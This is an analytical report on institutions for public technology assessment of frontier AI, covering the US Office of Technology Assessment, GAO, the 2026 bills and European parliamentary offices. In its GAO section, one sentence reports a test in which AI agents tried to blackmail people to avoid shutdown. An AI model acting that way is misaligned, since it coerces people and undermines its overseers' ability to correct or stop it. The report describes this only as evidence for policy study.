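# Institutions for public technology assessment of frontier AI systems

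## What public technology assessment is and what it must do for frontier AI

Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's likely effects and of the choices open to society, made to inform public decisions. Parliaments have commissioned such studies on nanotechnology, gene editing and the consequences of a long power cut. A newer subject is frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest capability reached at the time. A general-purpose system can write software, summarise a contract and answer a medical question without having been built specifically for any of these tasks. As capabilities advance, a system that counts as frontier AI this year may no longer count as such next year.

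Hahn and Chalk (1973), in *The Technology Assessment Act of 1972*, trace the term "technology assessment" to an October 1966 report by a US House of Representatives subcommittee led by Emilio Daddario. The subcommittee was worried about pesticides, radioactive waste and computer data banks, among other things, and wanted to learn early about the good and bad effects of new technology. According to Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, Congress's desire for its own source of advice mattered more in the end. Members had to vote on large technical programmes relying on the word of the executive agencies that proposed them. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to give them independent advice.

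Grunwald (2026), in *Science Advice to Parliaments*, describes three settings for technology assessment: advice to political institutions, support for public debate, and work inside universities and firms, where engineers adjust a design as they learn about its effects. Grunwald heads the German parliament's assessment office, so he writes as a practitioner of the first kind. Assessment is public when its results go to citizens or their representatives, who can act on them. A company may study the effects of its own product carefully without having to share the results.

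### Facts, options and values

An assessment can produce findings of fact, policy options and judgments of value, and much confusion about the subject comes from running these together.

The findings of fact cover much more than a technology's immediate effects. Hahn and Chalk included indirect and delayed consequences for society, the environment and the economy. In a 1967 statement that they reprint, Daddario asked assessors to look for desirable, undesirable and uncertain consequences. Uncertain consequences are easy to neglect because legislators usually prefer an answer to a list of unknowns.

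A policy option describes a course of action and its consequences without recommending it. In its *Technology Assessment Design Handbook* (2021), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), a congressional agency that now carries out technology assessments, includes designing such options in an assessor's job. Grunwald explains the same idea with an image from climate policy, in which researchers draw the map and politicians choose the route. Hahn and Chalk had written earlier that an assessment is "not a determination that a technology should or should not be employed". Practice was less strict from the start, though. Hahn and Chalk expected the new Office to send its reports to Congress with or without a recommendation, depending on the case.

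Judgments of value concern how much risk is acceptable and whose losses count for how much, and measurement cannot settle them. Grunwald leaves them to democratically elected bodies, but concedes that nobody can strictly separate facts from values. For example, an assessor who counts the money firms lose to cyberattacks but not the operations hospitals have to cancel has made a value judgment before giving any advice. Grunwald's remedy is for assessors to disclose their assumptions so that a reader can retrace each step. This works for readers with enough time and training, but most legislators have neither and will go by whether they trust the office.

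In participatory technology assessment, lay citizens learn about an issue, discuss it and judge it. The organisers record what the participants value and the reasons they give. *Participatory Technology Assessment*, from the Consortium for Science, Policy & Outcomes at Arizona State University, lists citizens' assemblies, citizens' juries and consensus conferences among the method's forms.

The dispute over whether lay people should have such a part predates the US Office. *Public Participation and Technology Assessment* (1974), a Congressional Research Service survey, reprints testimony from 1969 hearings in which John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories held that experts must make the assessments. Raphael Kasper of George Washington University thought it dangerous to conclude that modern technology had become too complex for the public to make rational decisions about it, though he admitted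 that hardly anyone had worked out how the public would take part. Pierce's argument is sound for findings of fact, since an untrained panel cannot tell whether a piece of code would break into a bank's computers, but it is weak for questions of value, on which technical experts have no more authority than other people.

### How assessment differs from evaluation, audit and regulation

People often use the term "technology assessment" interchangeably with the names of three similar activities. Consider an AI model that can find software flaws and write programs to exploit them.

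| Activity | What people ask about the model | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | Can it break into a computer network, how often, and with how much human help? | A measurement of one model |
| Independent audit | Does the developer meet stated safety requirements for it? | A finding on one developer's compliance |
| Technology assessment | Who gains and who loses as such models spread, and what could society do? | An account of effects, with policy options |
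| Regulation | What must developers and users do, and what happens if they do not? | A binding rule |

In an evaluation, testers might build a copy of a small company's network, plant known weaknesses in it, and count how many times the model breaks in. An auditor starts from a requirement, such as a developer's commitment to block requests for attack code, then checks that the block exists and tries to get around it.

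An assessor would want both results and would also examine matters that the tester and the auditor have no reason to look at. For example, hospitals run old computers that they cannot quickly repair, and the volunteers who maintain much of the world's free software could use the same model to find the flaws before criminals do, if they were given access first. The assessor then sets out options with the likely drawbacks of each. These options might include giving defenders a head start, requiring software companies to fix flaws faster, giving hospitals public money, or waiting for better evidence. A regulator, or a parliament making law, chooses one and enforces it.

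*The Technology Assessment Act of 1972* (U.S. Congress, 1972) legally separated assessment from testing by forbidding the new Office of Technology Assessment to run its own laboratories, pilot plants or test facilities. The boundary between assessment and regulation was more contentious. Kunkle recounts that critics of government interference spoke of "technology arrestment", and that Daddario replied heatedly that his committee did not intend rule-making. Daddario was right that the Office would have no regulatory powers, but the critics had a point about its effects, since a study that persuades a legislature to act can cost a firm as much as a regulator's order.

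### Four questions of public accountability

Whether an assessor is any good at the work is one matter, and whether the public can hold anyone to account through it is another. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. For an AI company the forum might be a parliament, a court or the public at large. An institution for technology assessment is useful to such a forum to the extent that it gives good answers to four questions:

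- Who chooses the question? Grunwald calls the setting of the agenda a political act, and an institution that examines only what a developer proposes has handed that act to the developer.
- Who can obtain the evidence? An assessor may have a legal right to documents and models, or may depend on an invitation that the company can withdraw.
- Who sees the findings? They may reach everyone, a few officials, or only the company that the assessor examined.
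- Who must answer them? Somebody may have a duty to reply in public, to change course or to explain a refusal. Often nobody has.

A body can be thoroughly competent and fail on all four. Imagine a government laboratory with the best cyber specialists in the country. A developer invites it to examine a new model for two weeks before release and suggests which abilities to test. The specialists find that the model can take over a small company's network without human help. They report this to the developer and to one ministry, under a confidentiality agreement, and the developer thanks them and releases the model on the planned date. The measurement was sound. But the developer chose the question and controlled the evidence, the hospitals and the parliament never heard of the result, and nobody had to respond to it. (The reverse can happen as well. A parliamentary committee with every power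 it could want may still misread the evidence, so good answers to the four questions are no substitute for knowing the subject.)

Public assessment need not mean publishing everything. Harvey Brooks, then dean of engineering at Harvard, told Daddario in 1967 that complete openness at every stage would destroy the integrity of an assessment. He wanted the arguments, data and evidence behind a decision open to public scrutiny and cross-examination, but not every tentative hypothesis that later turned out to be wrong. That distinction is sensible for drafts, but it helps less when the evidence itself is secret, as it often is with frontier AI.

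### The Collingridge dilemma

An assessor must also decide when to begin, and there is no good moment. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society can still redirect it but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, control has become expensive and slow. Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018) that writers on responsible innovation cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of Collingridge's argument.

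The second half of the dilemma has a social cause as well as a technical one. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes how people and institutions adjust their behavior around a technology, and how some of them become a constituency for keeping it. Before the cyber-capable model is released, nobody can say how many criminals will use it or how fast defenders will adapt. A year later there may be good figures, but by then thousands of firms may have built the model into their products. If the developer has let people download it, no one can recall the copies.

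One response to the dilemma is to give up on foresight. Larry Ruff, an economist at the University of California at San Diego, told Daddario's subcommittee that human societies are too complex for any committee to work out the effects of technology, even past technology. Kunkle quotes him recommending a fee on each polluter instead. His warning against overconfidence is fair, but a fee does not resolve the dilemma, because someone has to know what the pollution is and who emits it before they can charge for it. Tracing the damage from a cyberattack to the model that helped write the code would be harder than tracing smoke to a chimney.

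As Genus and Stirling explain, Collingridge advised keeping several technical options open, so that society does not come to depend on one, and preferring decisions that people can later correct. He did not conclude that society must predict better. He also thought that experience with similar decisions could help to avoid big mistakes while knowledge of the particular technology was still missing. On this view, an assessment is mainly a way to find out which choices will be hard to reverse, rather than a forecast. It has to continue after the technology is in use, because a single report before release would leave most of the work undone.

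### Speed, secrecy and technical complexity

All of this holds for technology in general. Frontier AI puts an assessor under three particular pressures.

The first is speed. CSPO says its participatory projects usually take between 18 months and three years, while the leading AI developers release several new models a year.

Secrecy comes in three kinds, which have different owners and different reasons behind them:

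- Commercial secrets belong to the developer. They include its training methods and the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces and that anyone would need in order to run a copy.
- National-security secrets belong to a government, for instance what its intelligence services know about foreign attackers.
- Hazardous information is detail that would help a reader to do harm, such as working instructions for an attack, whoever happens to hold it.

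US freedom of information law has exemptions for properly classified material and for trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The U.S. Congress allowed its assessment office to withhold studies on the grounds listed in that law, or where publication would violate security statutes. These grounds may not cover some hazardous information. For example, a description of how testers got a model to attack a network may be unwise to publish even if it is neither classified nor a trade secret.

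Technical complexity is the remaining pressure. According to Grunwald, even the German parliament's office, which has been assessing technology since 1990, obtains specialist knowledge from outside scientific institutions. Many specialists in frontier AI work for the companies whose systems are under assessment.

Five kinds of institution do this work for frontier AI or could take it on. Parliamentary assessment offices are standing bodies that assess technology for a legislature. In deliberation networks, separate organisations run the same citizens' panel at several sites and pool the results. A citizens' panel is a group of lay people who hear evidence and give recommendations. Its members are usually chosen by stratified lot, a random draw that keeps the mix of ages, incomes and so on close to that of the population. Government testing institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute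 and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examine AI models directly. International expert panels review the evidence for many countries at once. Independent auditors check developers from outside or, as embedded evaluators, work inside a company with continuing access to its models and staff.

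## How the US Congress assesses technology

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) advised the US Congress from 1974 until Congress closed it in 1995. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which mainly audits federal programmes, has since taken over most of its work. Of three plans from 2026, one would revive OTA under a new name, another would give GAO's science team a permanent basis in law, and the third would create a science adviser for Congress as a whole.

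### An OTA study from start to finish

In 1980 Congress was considering a bill to make manufacturers add taggants to commercial explosives. Taggants are chemical markers that investigators could in principle recover from bomb debris and use to trace the explosive back through the supply chain. A 2026 New Republic article calling for the return of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) describes the conflicting advice lawmakers received. Manufacturers told them that taggants would be expensive and would not work. Police forces, airport-safety officials and weapons engineers had their own views. Congress had to judge whether the markers would survive the explosion, whether they would then help to find the bomber, and at what cost.

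According to Graves and Schuman (2020) in *Science, Technology, and Democracy*, only a committee chair, OTA's director or its governing board could request a study. The governing board, called the Technology Assessment Board, consisted of twelve members of Congress, six from each party and six from each chamber. Its membership mattered a good deal because OTA received many more requests than it could take on. The equal split between parties prevented either one from filling the programme with its own questions.

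For a full assessment, OTA's staff worked with contractors, outside reviewers from several disciplines and people with a stake in the outcome. Some of these people usually sat on an advisory panel that criticised the plan and the drafts, but OTA alone was responsible for the report. The US National Academies, which also advise the government on science, tend to seek consensus among the experts who write their reports, whereas OTA could publish disagreements without resolving them.

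OTA had no laboratories of its own, so it mostly gathered and weighed existing evidence on taggants. It found that taggants could help the police, but it also found real technical doubts about their safety and about the cost of a tracing scheme. OTA laid out policy options without recommending for or against taggants. Congress then declined to require them, as the manufacturers had wanted.

The New Republic argues that the study at least meant lawmakers did not have to rely on the manufacturers' claims. That is probably right, but lobbying alone might have produced the same result. OTA's work on polygraphs is better evidence of its influence. In 1983 the Reagan administration wanted to use polygraphs more widely to find out who was leaking classified information. OTA concluded that the machine could detect stress but could not reliably show whether lying had caused it. Congress temporarily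 stopped the expansion, and a few years later it used the same findings in writing the Employee Polygraph Protection Act.

OTA does well on two of the four questions of public accountability, because elected representatives chose what it studied and anyone could read its reports unless they contained classified material. It does badly on the fourth, because nobody had a duty to respond to its findings. The question of evidence is less simple. Under the 1972 Act that created OTA, the Board can subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote, so with a board split six to six, members of both parties have to agree. But explosives are also easier to obtain than an unreleased AI model. A competent laboratory can buy some, mix in a marker and set it off, whereas outsiders can run an unreleased model only if its developer lets them.

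### What OTA cost and what Congress got for it

At its peak OTA had a budget of $22 million a year, or about $37 million in 2019 dollars. The law capped its permanent staff at 143, and contractors brought the total to a little over 200. An assessment took 18 months on average and could run to hundreds of pages. Over its lifetime OTA produced about 750 studies, roughly 35 a year.

Its readers thought well of it. In a 1990 survey of congressional staff that The New Republic cites, half the respondents called OTA very useful and none called it not useful. Three years later a study by the American Enterprise Institute and the Brookings Institution, two Washington think tanks of different political leanings, concluded that members of both parties considered the office highly credible. Some of the reports also lasted. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in the autumn of 2001, lawmakers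 at a hearing cited an OTA report on weapons of mass destruction from 1993, although the office itself had been gone for years. (Anthrax had not changed in the meantime. A study of what AI models can do would have gone out of date long before.)

Claims about the money OTA saved deserve more caution. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican who sat on the Board, told the Senate in 1995 that an OTA study had saved $368 million on computers for the Social Security Administration. He also credited OTA's warnings with helping to save $60 billion on the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, a federal body that subsidised substitutes for oil. Graves and Schuman remark that the second sum alone would have funded OTA for several thousand years. The computer figure is plausible, because OTA had examined a specific purchase. But oil prices had fallen by the time Congress gave up on synthetic fuels, which would have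 weakened the case for them even without a report.

### Why Congress closed OTA

The Republicans won the House in 1994 for the first time in 40 years, after promising to cut committee staff by a third. Newt Gingrich, the new Speaker, was looking for an agency to eliminate. Sternberg reports in *Congressional Decision To Disband OTA Prompts Dire Warnings From Supporters* that negotiators from the two chambers agreed to disband OTA on 27 July 1995. The spending act that ended its funding became law on 19 November. Congress did not repeal the 1972 Act, so OTA still exists in law, without money or staff.

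Graves and Schuman give three reasons why the leadership decided to close OTA. Closing it was a useful symbol, because a majority that gave up some of its own advisers could claim the moral authority to cut the executive branch. Republicans also resented some of OTA's work, particularly on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. And they suspected its staff and directors of leaning left, a reputation that went back to mismanagement in the 1970s.

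Graves and Schuman think the symbol counted for far more than the other two. They want Congress to rebuild its capacity, so they have an interest in showing that OTA did nothing wrong, but their best evidence comes from a supporter of abolition. David Mason of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, told a hearing in April 1995 that OTA did "good work and useful work" and could be a model for other agencies. The Senate debate did not split neatly by party either. Ted Stevens, a Republican, joined Grassley in defending OTA, while Harry Reid, a Democrat, called it a luxury.

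The leadership wanted to close something for symbolic reasons. It probably chose OTA because few members had any reason to miss it, rather than for the saving, which was less than one percent of the legislative branch's budget. OTA mainly served the committees, which were busy defending their own staff. An attempt to move its work to the Congressional Research Service (CRS), the part of the Library of Congress that answers members' questions, nearly succeeded, but the Librarian of Congress fought it off. The old grievances over missile defence and bias probably made it easier to close OTA, but there is little sign that they would have been enough on their own.

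### GAO as the successor

GAO could not take over at once because it lost almost a fifth of its own staff between 1994 and 1996. It began assessing technology on a small scale in 2002, and in January 2019 it gathered this work into a team called Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics (STAA). C&EN's *Meet the group providing science and technology information to the US Congress* (2019) reported that the team had 70 full-time staff and planned to have 140. The team has since grown to more than 100.

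Members of any committee or subcommittee with jurisdiction over a topic may ask GAO for an assessment. For example, two Democratic senators and a Republican asked for one on cleaner chemical manufacturing, which GAO limited to catalysts, solvents and continuous processing to keep the work manageable. Two outside boards help the team spot new technologies and review its drafts.

Congress had meanwhile ordered a review of what GAO and CRS could offer. The National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit that advises on how government works, completed it in 2019. *Prepared Remarks for Representative Mark Takano (CA-39)* (Takano, 2024) lists the gaps the Academy found. Congress lacked short and medium-term reports, somebody to consult informally, help with finding experts, and horizon scanning, which is an organised search for developments that will matter later. The Academy recommended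 strengthening the existing bodies and creating an advisory office. Takano, a California Democrat who has sponsored bills to revive OTA since 2019, pointed out that Congress had acted only on the first recommendation.

GAO's recent work on AI includes a report on how developers train, develop and deploy generative AI, which produces text, images or code. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) is a short briefing on AI agents, systems that act on their own to carry out tasks for a user. It draws on outside research. In one study, the best agent tested could finish about 30 percent of software development tasks without help, a figure now out of date. In another test, agents tried to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. GAO warned that many existing evaluation methods do not suit agents because they ignore how an agent interacts with other systems. The briefing ends with questions for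 policymakers, such as how to evaluate an agent before using it, but does not lay out policy options.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (May 2026) provides a method for comparing the United States with other countries in AI, but does not rank them. An analyst first selects the outcome that matters, such as influence over global technology standards, then finds indicators, analyses the data and develops policy options. GAO grouped the relevant factors under science and technology, human capital, governance, and the economy. To create the method, its staff searched the literature and then interviewed, surveyed and met experts from government, universities, industry and nonprofit organisations.

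GAO's description of these methods mentions no test of an unreleased model and no inspection of a developer's internal records. Interviews and literature searches can supply such evidence only if a company volunteers it. GAO has strong legal rights to federal agencies' records, but private developers have no general duty to open their files to it. GAO was commissioned to study national competitiveness, so it treats job losses and energy consumption as risks that a competitive country has to consider, rather than focusing mainly on the people who would bear them.

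FedScoop's *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years* describes GAO's plan for 2027 to 2032, which includes assessing how well AI policy and regulation work and streamlining the hiring of AI specialists. But GAO has only an acting head, and its internal IT unit has lost many people. CSRL's *OTA*, a page from the Center for Study of Responsive Law, which campaigns for OTA's return, reports that the House Appropriations Committee approved a 49 percent cut to GAO's funding in June 2025. Although committee approval alone does not make the cut law, a science team inside a larger agency is exposed to legislators' disputes with that agency, including those unrelated to science.

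### The proposals of 2026

Takano and four colleagues, including the Republican Jay Obernolte, introduced H.R. 10946 on 29 October 2026. It would amend the 1972 Act and rename OTA the Congressional Office of Technology. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress created to study biotechnology and national security, wrote the other two plans as model bills for any member to introduce. The *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) would write GAO's science team into law, and the *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026) would create a congressional science adviser with a small office.

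| | H.R. 10946 | Tech FUTURES Act (draft) | Tech CONNECT Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | OTA, revived under a new name | GAO's existing science team | A new adviser's office |
| Who is in charge | A board of House and Senate members from both parties | The head of GAO, who appoints a director after consulting committees | An adviser whom the leaders of both chambers appoint for five years |
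| Who may ask for help | Any member or committee | Any member or committee | Any member or committee |
| Deadline for replies | 14 days for technical assistance | None | None |
| Safeguard against party bias | Formal assessments balanced between the parties' requests, with a public annual count | A general duty to work without partisan bias | Appointments without regard to party |
| Publication | Completed assessments become public | No general duty to publish | No duty to publish |
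| Money | No sum | $13.4 million a year for ten years | No sum |

All three would open the door to ordinary members, which should give the new body more friends than OTA had in 1995.

The 14-day deadline in H.R. 10946 covers technical assistance, such as comments on a draft bill, which members could get without the Board's approval, as MeriTalk reports. Formal assessments would still go through the Board. An earlier version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2023), called for quick help without specifying a number of days. Two weeks is long enough to warn a member that a definition in a bill would miss half the AI systems it is meant to cover, but far too short to study how those systems affect hospitals or employment. Because only technical assistance would have a legal deadline, a small office would be tempted to delay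 the longer studies.

H.R. 10946 has an advantage in access to evidence. It amends the 1972 Act instead of replacing it, so the Board would presumably keep its subpoena power, as it would have under the 2023 version. The Tech CONNECT draft would require executive agencies to give the adviser any information requested unless a law forbids it. This could be valuable because a government testing institute may know more about an unreleased model than anyone else outside the company, although an agency might well cite trade-secret law to refuse. The Tech FUTURES draft creates no new right to evidence. It allows classified briefings and forbids visiting fellows to disclose commercially valuable information, but GAO would still need companies' consent to obtain that information.

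NSCEB's draft only authorises $13.4 million a year, although NSCEB describes it as appropriating that amount. An authorisation permits Congress to provide money, while an appropriation provides it. OTA has been authorised without receiving an appropriation for three decades. H.R. 10946 does not specify an amount. According to FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*, the latest request is for $6 million, which is the amount that Takano, Beyer and Casten (2025) requested to begin rebuilding the office. That is just over a quarter of OTA's peak budget, before adjusting for inflation, and equals what Anthropic and OpenAI together spent on lobbying in 2025, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*.

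The adviser in the Tech CONNECT draft would have a weak position. Congressional leaders would choose from six candidates, three from CRS and three from GAO's science team, which excludes anyone who doesn't already work there. Either chamber could remove the adviser by its own resolution. NSCEB also wants the adviser to hold monthly off-the-record briefings with experts from industry and academia. Speakers may be franker in private, but a company could then make claims to legislators that no outsider could check.

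No reported clause of H.R. 10946, and nothing in either draft, would oblige a developer or Congress itself to respond to a finding.

### Duplication and bias

Critics have called OTA redundant since at least 1980, when a book by the journalist Donald Lambro described it as an unnecessary agency that repeated work done elsewhere. The objection is stronger now that GAO has its own science team. H.R. 10946 would require the new office to coordinate with GAO and CRS. Its sponsors had already argued, in *Reps. Takano, Casten, Foster, Beyer Emphasize Need for Broader Technical Competence* (Office of Rep. Mark Takano, 2023), that GAO's support leaves gaps and that Congress should look at alternatives. Graves and Schuman would have GAO concentrate on federal programmes and spending, while a small separate office, free of GAO's bureaucracy, looked further ahead. NSCEB's adviser would mostly direct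 members to existing offices and research only questions outside those offices' remit.

The 2019 review supports H.R. 10946 less than its sponsors suggest. It confirmed the gaps, but it recommended strengthening existing bodies and adding an advisory office, which is closer to NSCEB's two drafts than to a revived OTA. For frontier AI, subpoena power is a better argument for the bill. GAO's published AI work relies on literature, interviews and surveys, so an office whose board can demand a developer's internal test results would not duplicate it. It is unclear whether the board would ever vote to use that power.

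The charge of bias is harder to answer because it concerns reputation as much as conduct. The sponsors answer it with the rule on balancing requests and the published count. These measures would not detect a slanted report, and they treat a trivial request as equal to an important one. But they would prevent the majority from taking over the office. From January 2027 the minority they protect will be the Republicans, whose leaders closed OTA.

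A count by party does not address bias towards companies, which is at least as serious a worry for frontier AI. Transformer reports that company-sponsored briefings already fill gaps in Congress's technical knowledge. H.R. 10946 would let the new office borrow scientists and engineers from universities, research institutes and industry for up to a year, with measures against conflicts of interest. Those measures would have to be strict, because an engineer who expects to return to an AI developer in twelve months has a reason to assess it leniently.

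### Prospects after January 2027

Any bill that has not passed when a Congress ends lapses, and the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The sponsors of H.R. 10946 introduced it with about two months left. Earlier bills had much longer and still failed. The 2019 bill died in committee (LegiScan, *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act*, 2019), and LegiScan records the same outcome for its 2022 successor. The 2023 bill and its Senate companion each went to a committee (GovInfo, 2023) and got no further. NSCEB's two drafts cannot lapse this way because they are not yet bills, and in July 2026 the commission was still inviting members to sponsor them.

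The next Congress looks friendlier to funding OTA. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports at least 259 Democrats to 173 Republicans in the next House, and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In a previous Democratic House, the appropriations committee approved $6 million for OTA for the 2020 fiscal year, but the final package, which a Republican Senate also had to accept, omitted the money. A funding bill in the next Congress would not need a Republican Senate's approval.

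The 2022 bill failed, though, even with Democrats controlling both chambers and the presidency. This time they will face a Republican president, and they fall short of the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate. Their announced plans for AI are mainly for investigations and hearings. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a select panel on AI because it would intrude on their jurisdictions. These leaders might object to an independent office for the same reason, though OTA's history suggests that committee chairs have more to gain from one than anyone else in Congress.

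Congress could reopen OTA without passing H.R. 10946 by funding it in the annual spending bill for the legislative branch, because the 1972 Act is still in force. The office would then operate under its old rules, which set no deadline for replies and give ordinary members no way to request a study.

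## Parliamentary assessment offices in Europe

European parliaments began copying OTA in the 1980s, well before Congress closed it. Denmark, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and France went first, and the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, followed in 1990. In most European systems, the government depends on the support of a parliamentary majority, which also controls the committees. A committee that picks its studies by majority vote may therefore pick only those that suit the government it is supposed to check, a problem Congress has only some of the time.

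### How the German office works

The Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB) took a long time to establish. Members debated a German counterpart to the US Office of Technology Assessment in 1973 without result, and two parliamentary commissions worked on the idea in the 1980s. According to Grunwald, who heads TAB, many people expected the new office to fail fairly quickly.

An outside research institution runs TAB under a contract that the Bundestag puts out to tender every five years. According to a Bundestag budget paper, the first contract went to a department of the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre. That department is now the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS), part of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, and it has won every tender since. The Bundestag funds TAB, and the contract requires scientific independence and ideological neutrality.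 The head of TAB takes no instructions from the leadership in Karlsruhe, so that the operator cannot use the office to lobby for itself. Grunwald thinks the regular tenders have kept TAB flexible. That is possible, since ITAS has had to offer new plans and often new partners, but it cannot be under much pressure from a competition it has won for 35 years.

A new round of topic selection starts about every 18 months. All committees and parliamentary groups may submit requests. They usually submit 40 to 50, and TAB has the resources for about 12 projects. TAB's staff assess the requests against scientific criteria and practical limits, then propose a programme. The Bundestag's research committee discusses the proposal with the help of a small group of rapporteurs, one from each party. The committee can change the programme and must approve it by consensus. TAB reports that about 50 proposals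 in the latest round led to three full projects and nine short studies, which the committee approved on 24 June 2026. One of the new projects will examine the potential and risks of AI agents. TAB will carry out the programme one project after another until the end of 2027.

For some topics, TAB first writes a preliminary study of what researchers already know, which the members use to narrow the question. After that, the politicians are not supposed to interfere with the work. TAB commissions reports from outside specialists, evaluates them, and writes its own report for the Bundestag, which usually includes several policy options.

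The project ends when the research committee formally accepts the report. Acceptance means only that TAB has delivered what the committee ordered, and the parties argue about the content afterwards. A party can therefore easily accept a report whose findings it dislikes, which protects TAB's independence but also allows every party to accept a report and then do nothing about it.

### What the consensus rule protects and what it costs

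Suppose the governing parties want 12 studies on industrial competitiveness, and the opposition wants one on how the police use AI. The opposition would lose a majority vote, but under the consensus rule it can refuse to approve the whole programme until the police study is included. OTA's evenly split board served a similar purpose, but the German rule covers every party, not just the two largest.

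The governing parties can also refuse. They might agree to a police study only if it leaves out the practice the opposition most wanted TAB to examine. Grunwald mentions that political discussion sometimes changes the topics, though he gives no example. A consensus rule is therefore good at getting a minority's subject onto the programme but less reliable at keeping the question focused.

Another drawback, Grunwald admits, is that the public hardly notices TAB's work, apart from a few reports such as the one on a long power cut. He suspects this is partly because the mass media prefer polarising statements, while TAB writes balanced reports for the whole Bundestag. The length of the reports probably does not help either. In 2023 TAB published five reports totalling 1,000 pages.

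Low visibility is also a problem inside parliament. After each election, 60 to 80 percent of the committee members are new, and most of them have never heard of TAB, so the staff have to introduce themselves again and rebuild trust. An office that few members know is easy to close, as OTA was. Grunwald credits the consensus rule with sparing TAB the party-political trouble that OTA ran into. He may be right, but OTA was closed even though its board had equal numbers from both parties. The Bundestag's unanimous approval of TAB's current mandate in 2023 is better evidence for his view.

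### France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom

Other parliaments divide the work between politicians and researchers differently. In France, members of the National Assembly and the Senate lead the parliamentary assessment office, OPECST, and author its reports. Parliament created the office after debates in the early 1980s on nuclear, space and cable programmes convinced it that it could not evaluate the government's decisions. Grunwald sees the French model as politicians using science for their own purposes. He has a point, because a reader from another party will wonder which conclusions came from the evidence and which from the author's politics. But the model also helps get members to pay attention, which Grunwald says TAB struggles to do every day. A senator who has spent months on a report knows what is in it and can defend it in the chamber.

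The Dutch Rathenau Institute is further from politics than TAB. It belongs to the Royal Academy of Sciences and has a rather loose connection to parliament, so it can more easily take up a subject that no party has asked about, or one that all the parties would prefer to avoid. TAB cannot do this, and Grunwald counts that as a strength because TAB never spends its money on topics in which the Bundestag has little interest. He is probably right about technologies that members understand well. But the Dutch arrangement looks safer for frontier AI, where specialists may see a serious risk years before any politician asks about it. Its weakness is that members have less reason to read a report they did not order.

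The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) mostly writes short briefings. MPs and peers founded it in 1989 with charitable money, because the Thatcher government would not fund such a service without proof that Parliament needed it. Parliament took over the funding in 1992 and made the office permanent in 2000.

POST's authors and its head choose topics based on parliamentary business, members' questions and new research. A board of ten parliamentarians, four outside experts and some senior officials advises them. For each briefing, the author reviews the literature, consults experts and stakeholders, and sends the draft out for peer review. POST has only eight science advisers, but doctoral students and academics can join for three months or more. Because staff choose the topics, no party can block one. But no committee has committed to discussing the result, whereas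 the German research committee does so when it orders a study. A short briefing also has less room to analyse policy options, though a busy MP is more likely to finish it.

### Studies of AI

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. TAB's *Study launched on the impact of ChatGPT and comparable systems* (2023) reports that the research committee ordered a study of the chatbot on 10 February 2023, with a focus on schools, universities and vocational training. The committee wanted the results for a public meeting with experts in April.

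Albrecht (2023) delivered *ChatGPT und andere Computermodelle zur Sprachverarbeitung* ("ChatGPT and other computer models for language processing") on 21 April. The Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB) usually commissions outside reports, but he had only ten weeks, which was too short to do so. He read the literature, held two online workshops with other technology assessors, and went to public events about ChatGPT. Because there was still little research on the social effects, he also drew on social networks and online media, more to collect experiences and critical questions than to establish firm evidence.

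His instructions were to focus on the free version of ChatGPT, which anyone could use. He found that its answers were often factually wrong and that their fluent style made the errors hard to notice. He therefore limited responsible use to tasks where users could judge the result themselves or where accuracy mattered less. He also warned that a few wealthy companies were coming to dominate development while public research institutions lost importance. He mostly set out questions for further study instead of policy options, which was sensible given how little evidence there was but left the committee with less to act on.

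On 14 March 2023, while Albrecht was still at work, OpenAI released a more capable model, GPT-4, without publishing technical details about it. His table of large language models has question marks for GPT-4's size and training data because TAB had no way to get this information.

TAB's report on AI and biological weapons comes closest to the questions developers' safety teams ask. EPTA's *Biotechnology and artificial intelligence*, a database entry, dates the project's start to September 2024. This time TAB commissioned outside work. ZNF's *Biotechnology And Artificial Intelligence* describes one such paper, on the knowledge and technology needed to develop and use a biological weapon. ZNF, a peace research centre at the University of Hamburg, worked on the paper for five months with a Vienna institute and presented the results in March 2025. The research committee approved TAB's final report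 on 8 July 2026.

In TAB's *Biotechnology and artificial intelligence*, a summary of the findings, the main conclusion is that the evidence does not settle whether AI models could substantially lower the barriers to developing biological weapons. The studies that TAB reviewed point in different directions:

- On written tests of relevant knowledge, several newer language models scored well above human experts.
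- In one study, students with little or no background in biology used several models together, and some of them came close to expert level or passed it on written questions and tasks.
- In the first large laboratory trial, similar students attempted basic steps towards producing a relatively simple virus. Models from mid-2025 helped them no more than ordinary internet tools did.

TAB gave most weight to the laboratory result and judged it unlikely, on current data, that AI would enable people without specialist knowledge to develop such weapons. That is reasonable, since a person can answer questions about a procedure and still fail to carry it out in the laboratory. But the trial tested beginners using models that were about a year old when the committee approved the report. TAB says that newer models might change the result, and that nobody knows how much AI might help doctoral students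 in biology.

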